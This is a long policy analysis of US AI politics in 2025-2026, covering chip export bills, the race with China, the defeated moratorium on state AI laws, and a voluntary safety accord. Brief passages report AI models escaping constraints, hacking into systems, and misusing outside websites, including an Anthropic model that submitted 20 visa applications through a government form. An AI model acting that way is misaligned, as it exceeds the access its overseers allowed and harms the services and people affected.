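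Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, backed the three bills for the first time that day, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His approval was the last one needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures. The final text was still to come, and both chambers then had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The GAIN AI Act shows how late a chip provision can be dropped, but its supporters never had an agreement with the House in 2025.

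Congress will accept a striking amount of intervention when the reason is China. Members who could not agree on asking OpenAI for an incident report were close to banning sales of a particular American chip and requiring trackers in others. The chip bills have a foreign target and would mainly cost one very rich industry money. Most of the big AI companies lobbied against them anyway. Anthropic did not, but it too has a commercial interest, since it sells no chips and competes with the Chinese developers who want them.

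### How large the American lead is

The step that both arguments share, that China is close behind, looks very different depending on what one measures.

China is far behind the United States in computing power. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This estimate compares single chips, so it understates the gap in total computing power if China also has fewer chips. If American companies had four times as many chips, each five times as powerful, they would have 20 times the computing power. Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leads, put the American advantage at perhaps "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times.

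*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated in November that Huawei's center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That 14-fold difference is near the low end of Lin's range, but one data center from each country is weak evidence of the national gap.

Exports could change this. According to FDD Action, three million H200 chips sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The group supports the bill, and actual sales have been far below that number. But its reasoning is sound, because if China's own factories are the bottleneck, imports are the quickest way to get more computing power.

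The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in computing power. Chinese models are good enough for American companies to choose them over American models. Either computing power matters less than the protection argument assumes, or Chinese developers are getting some of its benefits without owning the chips.

### Distillation and open-weight models

One way to get those benefits is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

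The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's claim would be convenient for the US government if true, because it implies that China can't keep up without copying. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the matter.

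Although distillation is only one factor among several, it weakens the speed argument. When an American company releases a better model, its competitors can train their own models on the outputs and gain some of the improvement too. Distillation is also a problem for the chip bills, because a developer can query an American model without smuggled Blackwell chips. The natural remedy would be to require American frontier developers to check who their customers are and watch for bulk copying, which the chip bills don't do.

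Chinese open-weight models present the opposite problem, since the technology flows into the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on these models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairmen called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

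Supporters of the speed argument can use this report. If a federal law made American developers wary of publishing their weights, more customers would presumably go to Chinese developers. That is a good reason to write the rules for open models carefully. But Airbnb and the others chose Chinese models when no federal safety duty existed, so regulation can't have caused that choice, and price seems a more likely reason.

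### Whether China would slow down too

The speed argument also assumes that Chinese developers would continue without restraint, but they already have to register public chatbots with the authorities before launch. The checks involved have mostly concerned political content. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

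The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

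An essay doesn't have the force of law, and a government that is behind has a strong reason to talk about caution, since a general slowdown would help it catch up. These statements don't show that China would honor a pause, but they make it harder to claim that Beijing considers the danger an American invention, a view closer to President Trump's.

How much the race with China matters depends on what a law requires. A long pause would be very risky for the United States if China ignored it, but a duty to report incidents would be worth having even if China did nothing similar, because its benefits don't depend on anyone else's cooperation. Johnson's remark was about a moratorium, and it is much less convincing when applied to the transparency bills before Congress.

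### How much time a safety duty would cost

The last step of the speed argument depends entirely on how much delay the duties would cause, which nobody seems to have measured. Neither Trump nor Johnson gave an estimate in September, and supporters of the duties don't appear to have produced one either.

Reporting requirements probably cause almost no delay, because staff can write a safety framework or an incident report while the engineers keep working. If a developer needed ten people for this at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, or 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after California's law took effect, so the law didn't stop the leading companies. It is impossible to say whether it delayed them by a week, because there is no way to observe what they would have done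 without it.

A mandatory government test before release could shrink the American lead more. The Romney group's bill of 2024 allowed 90 days for a review. Suppose the best Chinese models are seven months behind and an American company finishes a new model every six months. If each model waited 90 days, every release would come three months late, and the American lead in released products would fall from seven months to four. It would then stay at four, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

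The loss could be smaller than this. Developers already spend time on their own tests before a release, and officials could do some of their review at the same time. Chinese developers also can't distill a model that is still under review, so delaying its release to American customers would partly delay them too. But a company waiting for approval earns nothing from its new model and learns nothing from its users, which could slow the next one. Under the 2024 bill, an appeal could take another 90 days. Losing six months out of seven would be serious, and a supporter of the speed argument would be right to object.

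A country with a lead can use some of that time for testing. If export controls added three months to the US lead over China, they would make up for the delay from a 90-day review. A senator who votes for the chip bills because they will widen the lead therefore has less reason to say that the country has no time for testing.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. CAISI already examines models, and Congress could ask it to publish how long each examination took and whether the company postponed a release because of it.

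## Populists and economic nationalists in the debate

Senators Banks and Warren sponsor the same chip bill, but he talks mostly about Chinese military power and she talks about Nvidia's profits. People support regulating AI models for equally mixed reasons. Some of the politicians who want regulation first quarreled with the technology industry over children, censorship or foreign workers before they took up catastrophic risk.

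A populist presents an issue as a conflict between ordinary people and an elite, which in AI policy means the large technology companies. An economic nationalist puts domestic industry, domestic workers and technological independence, especially from China, ahead of free trade. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House who now hosts the podcast *War Room*, is both. Banks is mainly an economic nationalist. Senator Sanders is a left-wing populist who shares the nationalists' concern for American workers but wants to negotiate with China.

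Being a populist or an economic nationalist does not determine a politician's position on AI regulation. President Trump fits both labels, and he opposes new limits on AI companies. His administration could even describe its plan to sell American chips around the world as economic nationalism, since it aims to make other countries depend on American products.

### Six politicians and their remedies

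Bannon was attacking the technology industry well before he called for tests on AI models. In January 2025 he told an interviewer that there were two sets of oligarchs, one on Wall Street and one in "the apartheid state of Silicon Valley", according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). He was then fighting Elon Musk over work visas, which he thought were unfair to US-born workers. A year later he was talking about jobs, and *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that people need to enter a profession in their twenties and that AI "is blocking that" in administrative, managerial and junior technical work.

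In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios reported that Humans First, a conservative group, had organized the letter. The signatories compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and warned of models that could help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Their proposal is much stronger than the disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act and resembles the pre-release review that the Romney group proposed in 2024.

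Senator Hawley has sponsored bills against several harms. Besides his bills on model testing and on liability for hacking, he introduced one to ban American investment in Chinese AI development and trade with China in AI technology. Mitchell quotes him as saying that beating China means limiting its ability "to leverage our own technology". Each of these bills would take a decision away from technology companies, so corporate power seems to be the harm he puts first. He did not make rogue AI central to his case for the testing bill until 2026.

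Senator Blackburn puts children and artists first. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry, and its ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. She has also long promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. Her draft Trump America AI Act would create a single federal rulebook to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", and she says Trump asked her to introduce it. The draft includes a program for evaluating advanced AI, but she seldom raises it first. She told Mitchell that every industrial sector has regulation except companies in "the virtual space".

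Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, cared most about states' powers and wanted Congress to leave state AI laws alone. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, fears that China will get American technology. He would restrict exports and give American buyers priority in buying chips, and his bills impose no safety duties on model developers.

Sanders begins with jobs and the power of AI companies. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that AI could "eliminate tens of millions of jobs" and make it harder for young people to start work. But the bill he announced with Representative Casar addresses catastrophic risk, since it would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A pause might also delay job losses, but it would not help people AI has already replaced.

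### Republicans who want to build faster

Senator Cruz has been the main opponent of these politicians within the Republican Party. IAPP reported that at one hearing he attacked Biden's AI order for encouraging audits, risk assessments and certification, and called government guidance on good practice "something out of Orwell". His SANDBOX Act would help developers try new uses of AI that outdated federal rules hinder, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*.

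Cruz also argues from the Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between states, and a model trained in one state may have users in all fifty. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience he was "a ferocious believer in federalism" but that Congress should set the rules for interstate commerce. This is a reasonable argument for a national law, but a weaker one for stopping the states before a national law exists.

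David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, shared Cruz's view of state laws. In his December 2025 order, Trump told them to recommend a federal law that would override state laws in conflict with the administration's policy. Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive" to the industry, but he admitted to Mitchell that this group, which its critics call accelerationists, was by far the strongest on paper.

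### How a ban on state AI laws got through the House

The two sides had their biggest fight in the summer of 2025. A year earlier, the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to give Congress time to write a national law. Cruz raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

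A House committee put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed that month by 215 votes to 214. Many members seem not to have noticed the AI provision. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a Senate speech, Merkley (2025) complained that it was "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill". Greene wrote on 3 June that she "would have voted NO" if she had known about it, and threatened to vote against the package if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. Given the one-vote margin, her switch alone would have been enough to defeat the package.

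The package was a reconciliation bill, confined to spending and taxes, so a plain ban on state AI laws would probably not have qualified. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding, which states would lose if they enforced AI laws. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, put the amount at stake at $500 million, while Senator Cantwell said the wording threatened the whole $42 billion broadband program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

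Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that Sacks and Kratsios supported it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Cruz's staff argued that the moratorium would help the country beat China and spare small developers from conflicting laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote against it in the New York Times.

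Most of the opposition came from the states. Inside Privacy reported that 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states sent letters opposing it. NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, signed another letter on behalf of states, cities and counties. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were also opposed.

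### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Cruz could not lose many Republican votes, so over the last weekend of June he made a deal with Blackburn. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep some laws, including those on child safety and on copying an artist's voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act.

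The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, warned that many of the laws Blackburn cared about might fail this test. For example, if a state required chatbot companies to check their users' ages, a company could call the cost an undue burden, and the state would risk its broadband funds until a court decided. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night that also cast doubt on the exemptions, and advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders the next day.

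On Monday, 30 June, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original and wanted the first hour of *War Room* to attack it. According to Nguyen, Bannon then spoke to Blackburn, promised her his audience's support and told her she didn't have to compromise. Davis said 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it.

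At eight that evening Blackburn announced that the language was "not acceptable". An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. The Senate voted after four in the morning on 1 July. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of individual votes, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the provision. Trump signed the package without it three days later.

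The fight was closer than the final margin makes it look. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for the amendment, it needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine provided those four votes, and States Newsroom had reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin would probably oppose the moratorium too. The real majority may have been only a few votes. Once the amendment had enough support to pass, other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

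Nguyen treats the result as a show of strength by Bannon and Davis, but much of that account comes from the two men themselves. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, supported their version. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. Spread evenly, 9,000 contacts would have been about 90 per senator, which an office would notice but could resist. LawAI's analysis gave Blackburn a good reason to withdraw whether or not anyone called. Trump's silence probably mattered more for the other Republicans. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never told senators so in public.

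Technology lobbyists and the administration tried to revive the moratorium through the defense bill in November 2025. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the moratorium's opponents, along with governors as different as Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis. That attempt failed too, and Trump issued his order against state AI laws in December.

### How much catastrophic risk figured in 2025

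Catastrophic risk played very little part in the case against the moratorium on state AI laws, judging by what opponents said and wrote. In her floor speech, Blackburn talked about online privacy, children, and the names and likenesses of entertainers, broadcasters and authors. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote that the provision would undo "all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI, a term that covers far more than weapons. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a Republican legislator said that a child-protection law had only just passed and the moratorium would undo it.

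The most powerful witnesses raised child safety. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's death, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Davis told the White House that AI companies wanted to take copyrighted work, harm children for profit and "cancel conservatives". He did not mention weapons or loss of control in the remarks Nguyen quoted.

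Greene came somewhat closer to a catastrophic-risk argument, because she thought it too dangerous to restrict the states for ten years while AI was changing. People who worry about catastrophe also argue for keeping options open. But she called the provision a violation of states' rights and described no particular disaster. The groups that did worry about catastrophe, such as the Future of Life Institute, were mostly outside Congress.

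Senators wanted to protect children and country singers, but their vote against the moratorium also mattered a great deal for catastrophic risk. Newsom signed California's SB 53 three months later, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Under the moratorium, any state that enforced such a law would have put its broadband money at risk, so the rules that now bind frontier developers exist partly because of that vote.

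### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

By September 2026 catastrophic risk had become much more prominent in the debate. On 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several hundred people attended the Future of Life Institute's all-day "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. The institute had published 33 principles in March, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must be accountable for it, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). NPR's list of speakers included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Axios reported that Coxon would also take part.

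Sanders told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and said that Congress had been asleep under both parties. He wanted Trump to meet with China's president, Xi Jinping, the following week and negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He also asked AI executives to stop paying for campaigns against candidates who favor guardrails.

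Bannon spoke after Sanders and agreed with him about the AI companies, saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". On China, however, he wanted isolation rather than a treaty. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes his demand that the United States "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before it turned to regulation at home. NPR's later report, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026), also found that their proposals differed widely.

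They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." That would leave the decision to Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before. Bannon blames the technology companies for Trump's position, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). The legislation Sanders wants would have a firmer legal basis than an executive order but needs the support of 60 senators. Warren endorsed a pause the next day, which gave Sanders another Democratic ally but did not add Republican support.

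### Why a coalition that can block may not be able to build

Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said after the 2025 vote, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Senators can block a measure together even if they oppose it for different reasons. If 20 opposed it to protect children, 15 to protect states' powers, 10 to protect artists and 6 because of catastrophic risk, they would have the 51 votes needed to take it out of a budget bill. A bill about catastrophic risk alone would start with only 6 of the 60 votes it needs.

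The FRONTIER Act has roughly this problem, since it lacks the jobs provisions Sanders wants and the approval before release that Bannon wants. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so politicians who fought for states' powers in 2025 would have to accept a smaller version of what they voted down. Roll Call reported that this provision had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Trahan told the Assembly that the bill should "just be the start", which may reassure supporters of further regulation but worry its opponents.

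Senator Marsha Blackburn might be easier to win over than Greene would have been. In 2025 she objected that Congress was blocking state protections without passing any of its own, and her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) shows she wanted "federally preemptive legislation" on child safety and privacy. Cruz's allies might also support a narrow bill because it limits the states. If the FRONTIER Act passes, it may well get votes from both sides of the 2025 fight and face opposition from some of the people who won that fight.

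A moratorium on new data centers, which Sanders called for in December 2025, would divide the coalition more sharply. It appeals to people worried about jobs, electricity bills or the land next to their houses. But computing power is America's clearest advantage over China, and a halt to construction would shrink the lead that Banks's chip bills are meant to widen. A nationwide halt would also overrule states that want the investment, so a defender of states' powers would have to oppose it.

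Blocking new data centers in the US is also a poor way to prevent catastrophe, because developers could keep improving models in the data centers they have or build abroad. Trump complained in September that Google was planning a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get at home, according to the post that Solender linked. The House was then preparing to vote on a much smaller measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, to shield households from higher energy costs due to data centers. The bill would address one popular grievance without slowing AI much, and economic nationalists have little reason to oppose it.

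Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Bannon signed a public call for one in October 2025, but they again disagree about China. In Sanders's view, a ban works because both the United States and China stop. Bannon wants to cut China off first, and Beijing already objects to the milder chip bills. The two approaches aren't strictly incompatible, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to it. But a treaty would require inspectors and some cooperation between the two governments, and Bannon's audience seems unlikely to accept that.

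Banks's reasoning is even harder to reconcile with a ban. He says the AI race will determine military superiority. If so, a country that stops short of the most powerful systems gives up that superiority unless it can be sure that its rival has stopped too. Economic nationalists could support a ban that takes effect only once China accepts the same limits and inspectors can check compliance, but Sanders would probably consider that far too slow.

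### Is catastrophic risk a weapon against the companies?

Opponents of regulation often accuse its supporters of ulterior motives. In July 2025 Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use state rules to impose "woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed him. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "a lot of negative forces" were bringing up the dangers of AI.

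This accusation fits Bannon better than any other politician. Between January 2025 and May 2026 his focus moved from visas to state laws, then to jobs and biological weapons, but his target was always the technology companies. Joe Allen, a writer on his side of the argument, said openly that states should be used to "throw sand in the gears" and impede the companies' progress. Someone who mainly wanted to hurt Silicon Valley would behave in much the same way, taking up each new danger as it became useful.

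Another, more innocent explanation is that the evidence changed. Bannon signed the letter about biological weapons and infrastructure a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But he had signed against superintelligence six months before that announcement, so Mythos can't be the whole reason.

Populists reply that the companies' power is part of the danger. Bannon said in 2025 that he was not against AI but against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", meaning Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. His concern has some basis, since the leading developers still write their own safety rules. But his chosen remedy is an odd way to restrain big companies, because they can afford tests and paperwork more easily than small rivals can. The approvals would also come from an administration that Bannon considers captive to the industry.

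Bannon's motives have no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They matter more to people who need his side's votes, because an ally with other priorities may give up catastrophic-risk protections in exchange for something else. Few people doubt Blackburn's sincerity about children, and in June 2025 she was ready to accept a five-year freeze on many state AI laws, partly to help a bill on children's online safety. Her exemptions did not mention state laws on catastrophic risk, so the freeze would have covered them.

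## Executive orders and voluntary agreements in place of a statute

Steve Bannon told the Pro-Human AI Assembly that Congress would be too slow and that the president would have to act. President Trump also sees no need for a new law, but because he thinks the government already has enough power over AI companies. Whether it does depends on what the government wants to do. Criminal law lets prosecutors punish some harms after they occur, and President Biden used a Cold War statute to make developers tell the government about their models. Neither power would let a president stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and it is hard to find a statute that clearly would.

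### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. Presidents have mostly used it to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' or to pay for factories. But section 705 also lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department has long used this power to require manufacturers to answer surveys.

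Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Companies training or planning to train a model above the order's compute threshold had to describe the training, how they protected it from intruders, and who held the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to elicit dangerous behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

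The order required companies to report test results to the Commerce Department but set no standard the results had to meet. A company that found its model could help someone make a pathogen had to tell the department, but could still release the model.

Republicans and industry groups objected that the act concerns production for national defense and that Biden was using it to regulate a civilian product. Defenders fairly answered that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model that is good at hacking could threaten. They had more trouble explaining why the duty should be permanent. Commerce's surveys had usually been one-time studies, but in September 2024 the department proposed making developers report every quarter, which looks much more like regulation. Opponents could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme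 Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. A quarterly reporting requirement probably doesn't raise such a question, but a licensing system built on the same section would have been much easier to attack.

No court ruled on any of this. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its rule, so the duty lasted less than 15 months. The voluntary testing under Biden's policy continued under Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute (CAISI since 2025) test major models before and after release.

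A president can probably still demand information from developers, at least for a particular study, but Trump has chosen not to. A president who ordered a company to keep a model off the market would face the problem President Truman faced in 1952, when the Supreme Court held that he could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because no statute allowed it.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

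Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is mostly about removing regulations, building data centers and selling American AI abroad, but it also recommends that the government test frontier models for national-security risks. CAISI would lead the testing in partnership with the developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also calls for tests of Chinese models, research into how to control AI systems, and DNA screening by suppliers to federally funded laboratories.

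The administration therefore kept much of the misuse argument from Biden's order but dropped the compulsory reports. The plan only gives instructions and suggestions to federal agencies, so a developer that declined to take part in the testing would not break any rule.

### Testing after Mythos

The White House became more involved in testing around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. That spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage CAISI. The news site The Information reported this in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

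CAISI was poorly prepared for the extra attention. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has filled in since.

In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a category of "covered frontier models", although he had earlier revoked Biden's AI order. The administration continued to describe its approach as voluntary, and the testing that Senator Hawley welcomed in September was still informal.

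Little is public about what the tests found. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and Speaker Johnson invited AI executives to the White House after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. On 29 September they announced an agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now includes xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models,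 did not sign.

Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not
- an internal team with enough authority to oversee those controls
- an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work
- a committee of its board of directors to review the internal and external reports

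The accord set no deadlines, but the White House added some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete their work.

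The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The outside audit is the most useful of them, since an outsider may notice problems that employees have stopped noticing. But each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. If an auditor found that a company's controls didn't keep its agents offline, nothing announced so far would require the board to tell the government or hold back the next model.

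Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but to do it well they would need to see one another's audits, and the accord does not appear to give them access. Johnson described it more modestly, as a voluntary "statement of principles". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

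News from that week supported both sides of the argument about self-policing. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But Duball wrote that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. A company whose caution varies this much between spring and September is a problem for any system that depends on its judgment.

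The signatories presented the accord as incomplete. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump had promised earlier that day not to support guardrails on AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

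Trump was also reluctant to make binding agreements with other countries. During Xi Jinping's visit the week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," Trump said on the 29th.

### A new name for AI

Also on 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had announced the new term, "super intelligence", at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reported that he also promised there to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it.

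The order can't amend the federal statutes that define "artificial intelligence", so it does not change any developer's duties. By October, however, the testing office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The House Science Committee's bill would rename it again.

The order could also cause confusion in Congress. Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the older, stronger sense. The government's new usage would also cover America.gov, the chatbot Trump unveiled the same day to help people use government services. Anyone drafting a ban will need to define the systems it covers without relying on the word "superintelligence".

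### From "voluntary" to "not optional"

In early October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

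The force's first test came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused outside websites. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The force responded on 9 October that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it wrote in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

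On paper, the force's demand is broader than California's SB 53. The force asked for reports of any incident, without defining the term. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report about the visa applications, because nobody died or was hurt.

Its legal basis is much weaker. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, but the memorandum's four promises did not include incident reporting, and companies that never signed it made no commitment. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the force also did not explain what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

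Anthropic would still have been unwise to ignore the statement. A company that wants federal contracts, export licenses or a successful stock offering has good reason to please the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. Such pressure can work quickly, but it works best on companies that need something from the government, and officials can choose whom to pressure based on which companies they like.

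### How the accord compares with a statute

California's SB 53 is a convenient comparison because it is already in force. Executive Order 14110 falls between voluntary agreements and a law like SB 53 because it relied on an existing statute for authority.

| | September 2026 accord | Order 14110's reports | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Companies training models above the threshold, or planning to | Every developer above the threshold, with heavier duties for large ones |
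| Who can see the results | The company's board; no announced duty to publish | The Commerce Department | The public sees frameworks and summaries; the state gets some reports in confidence |
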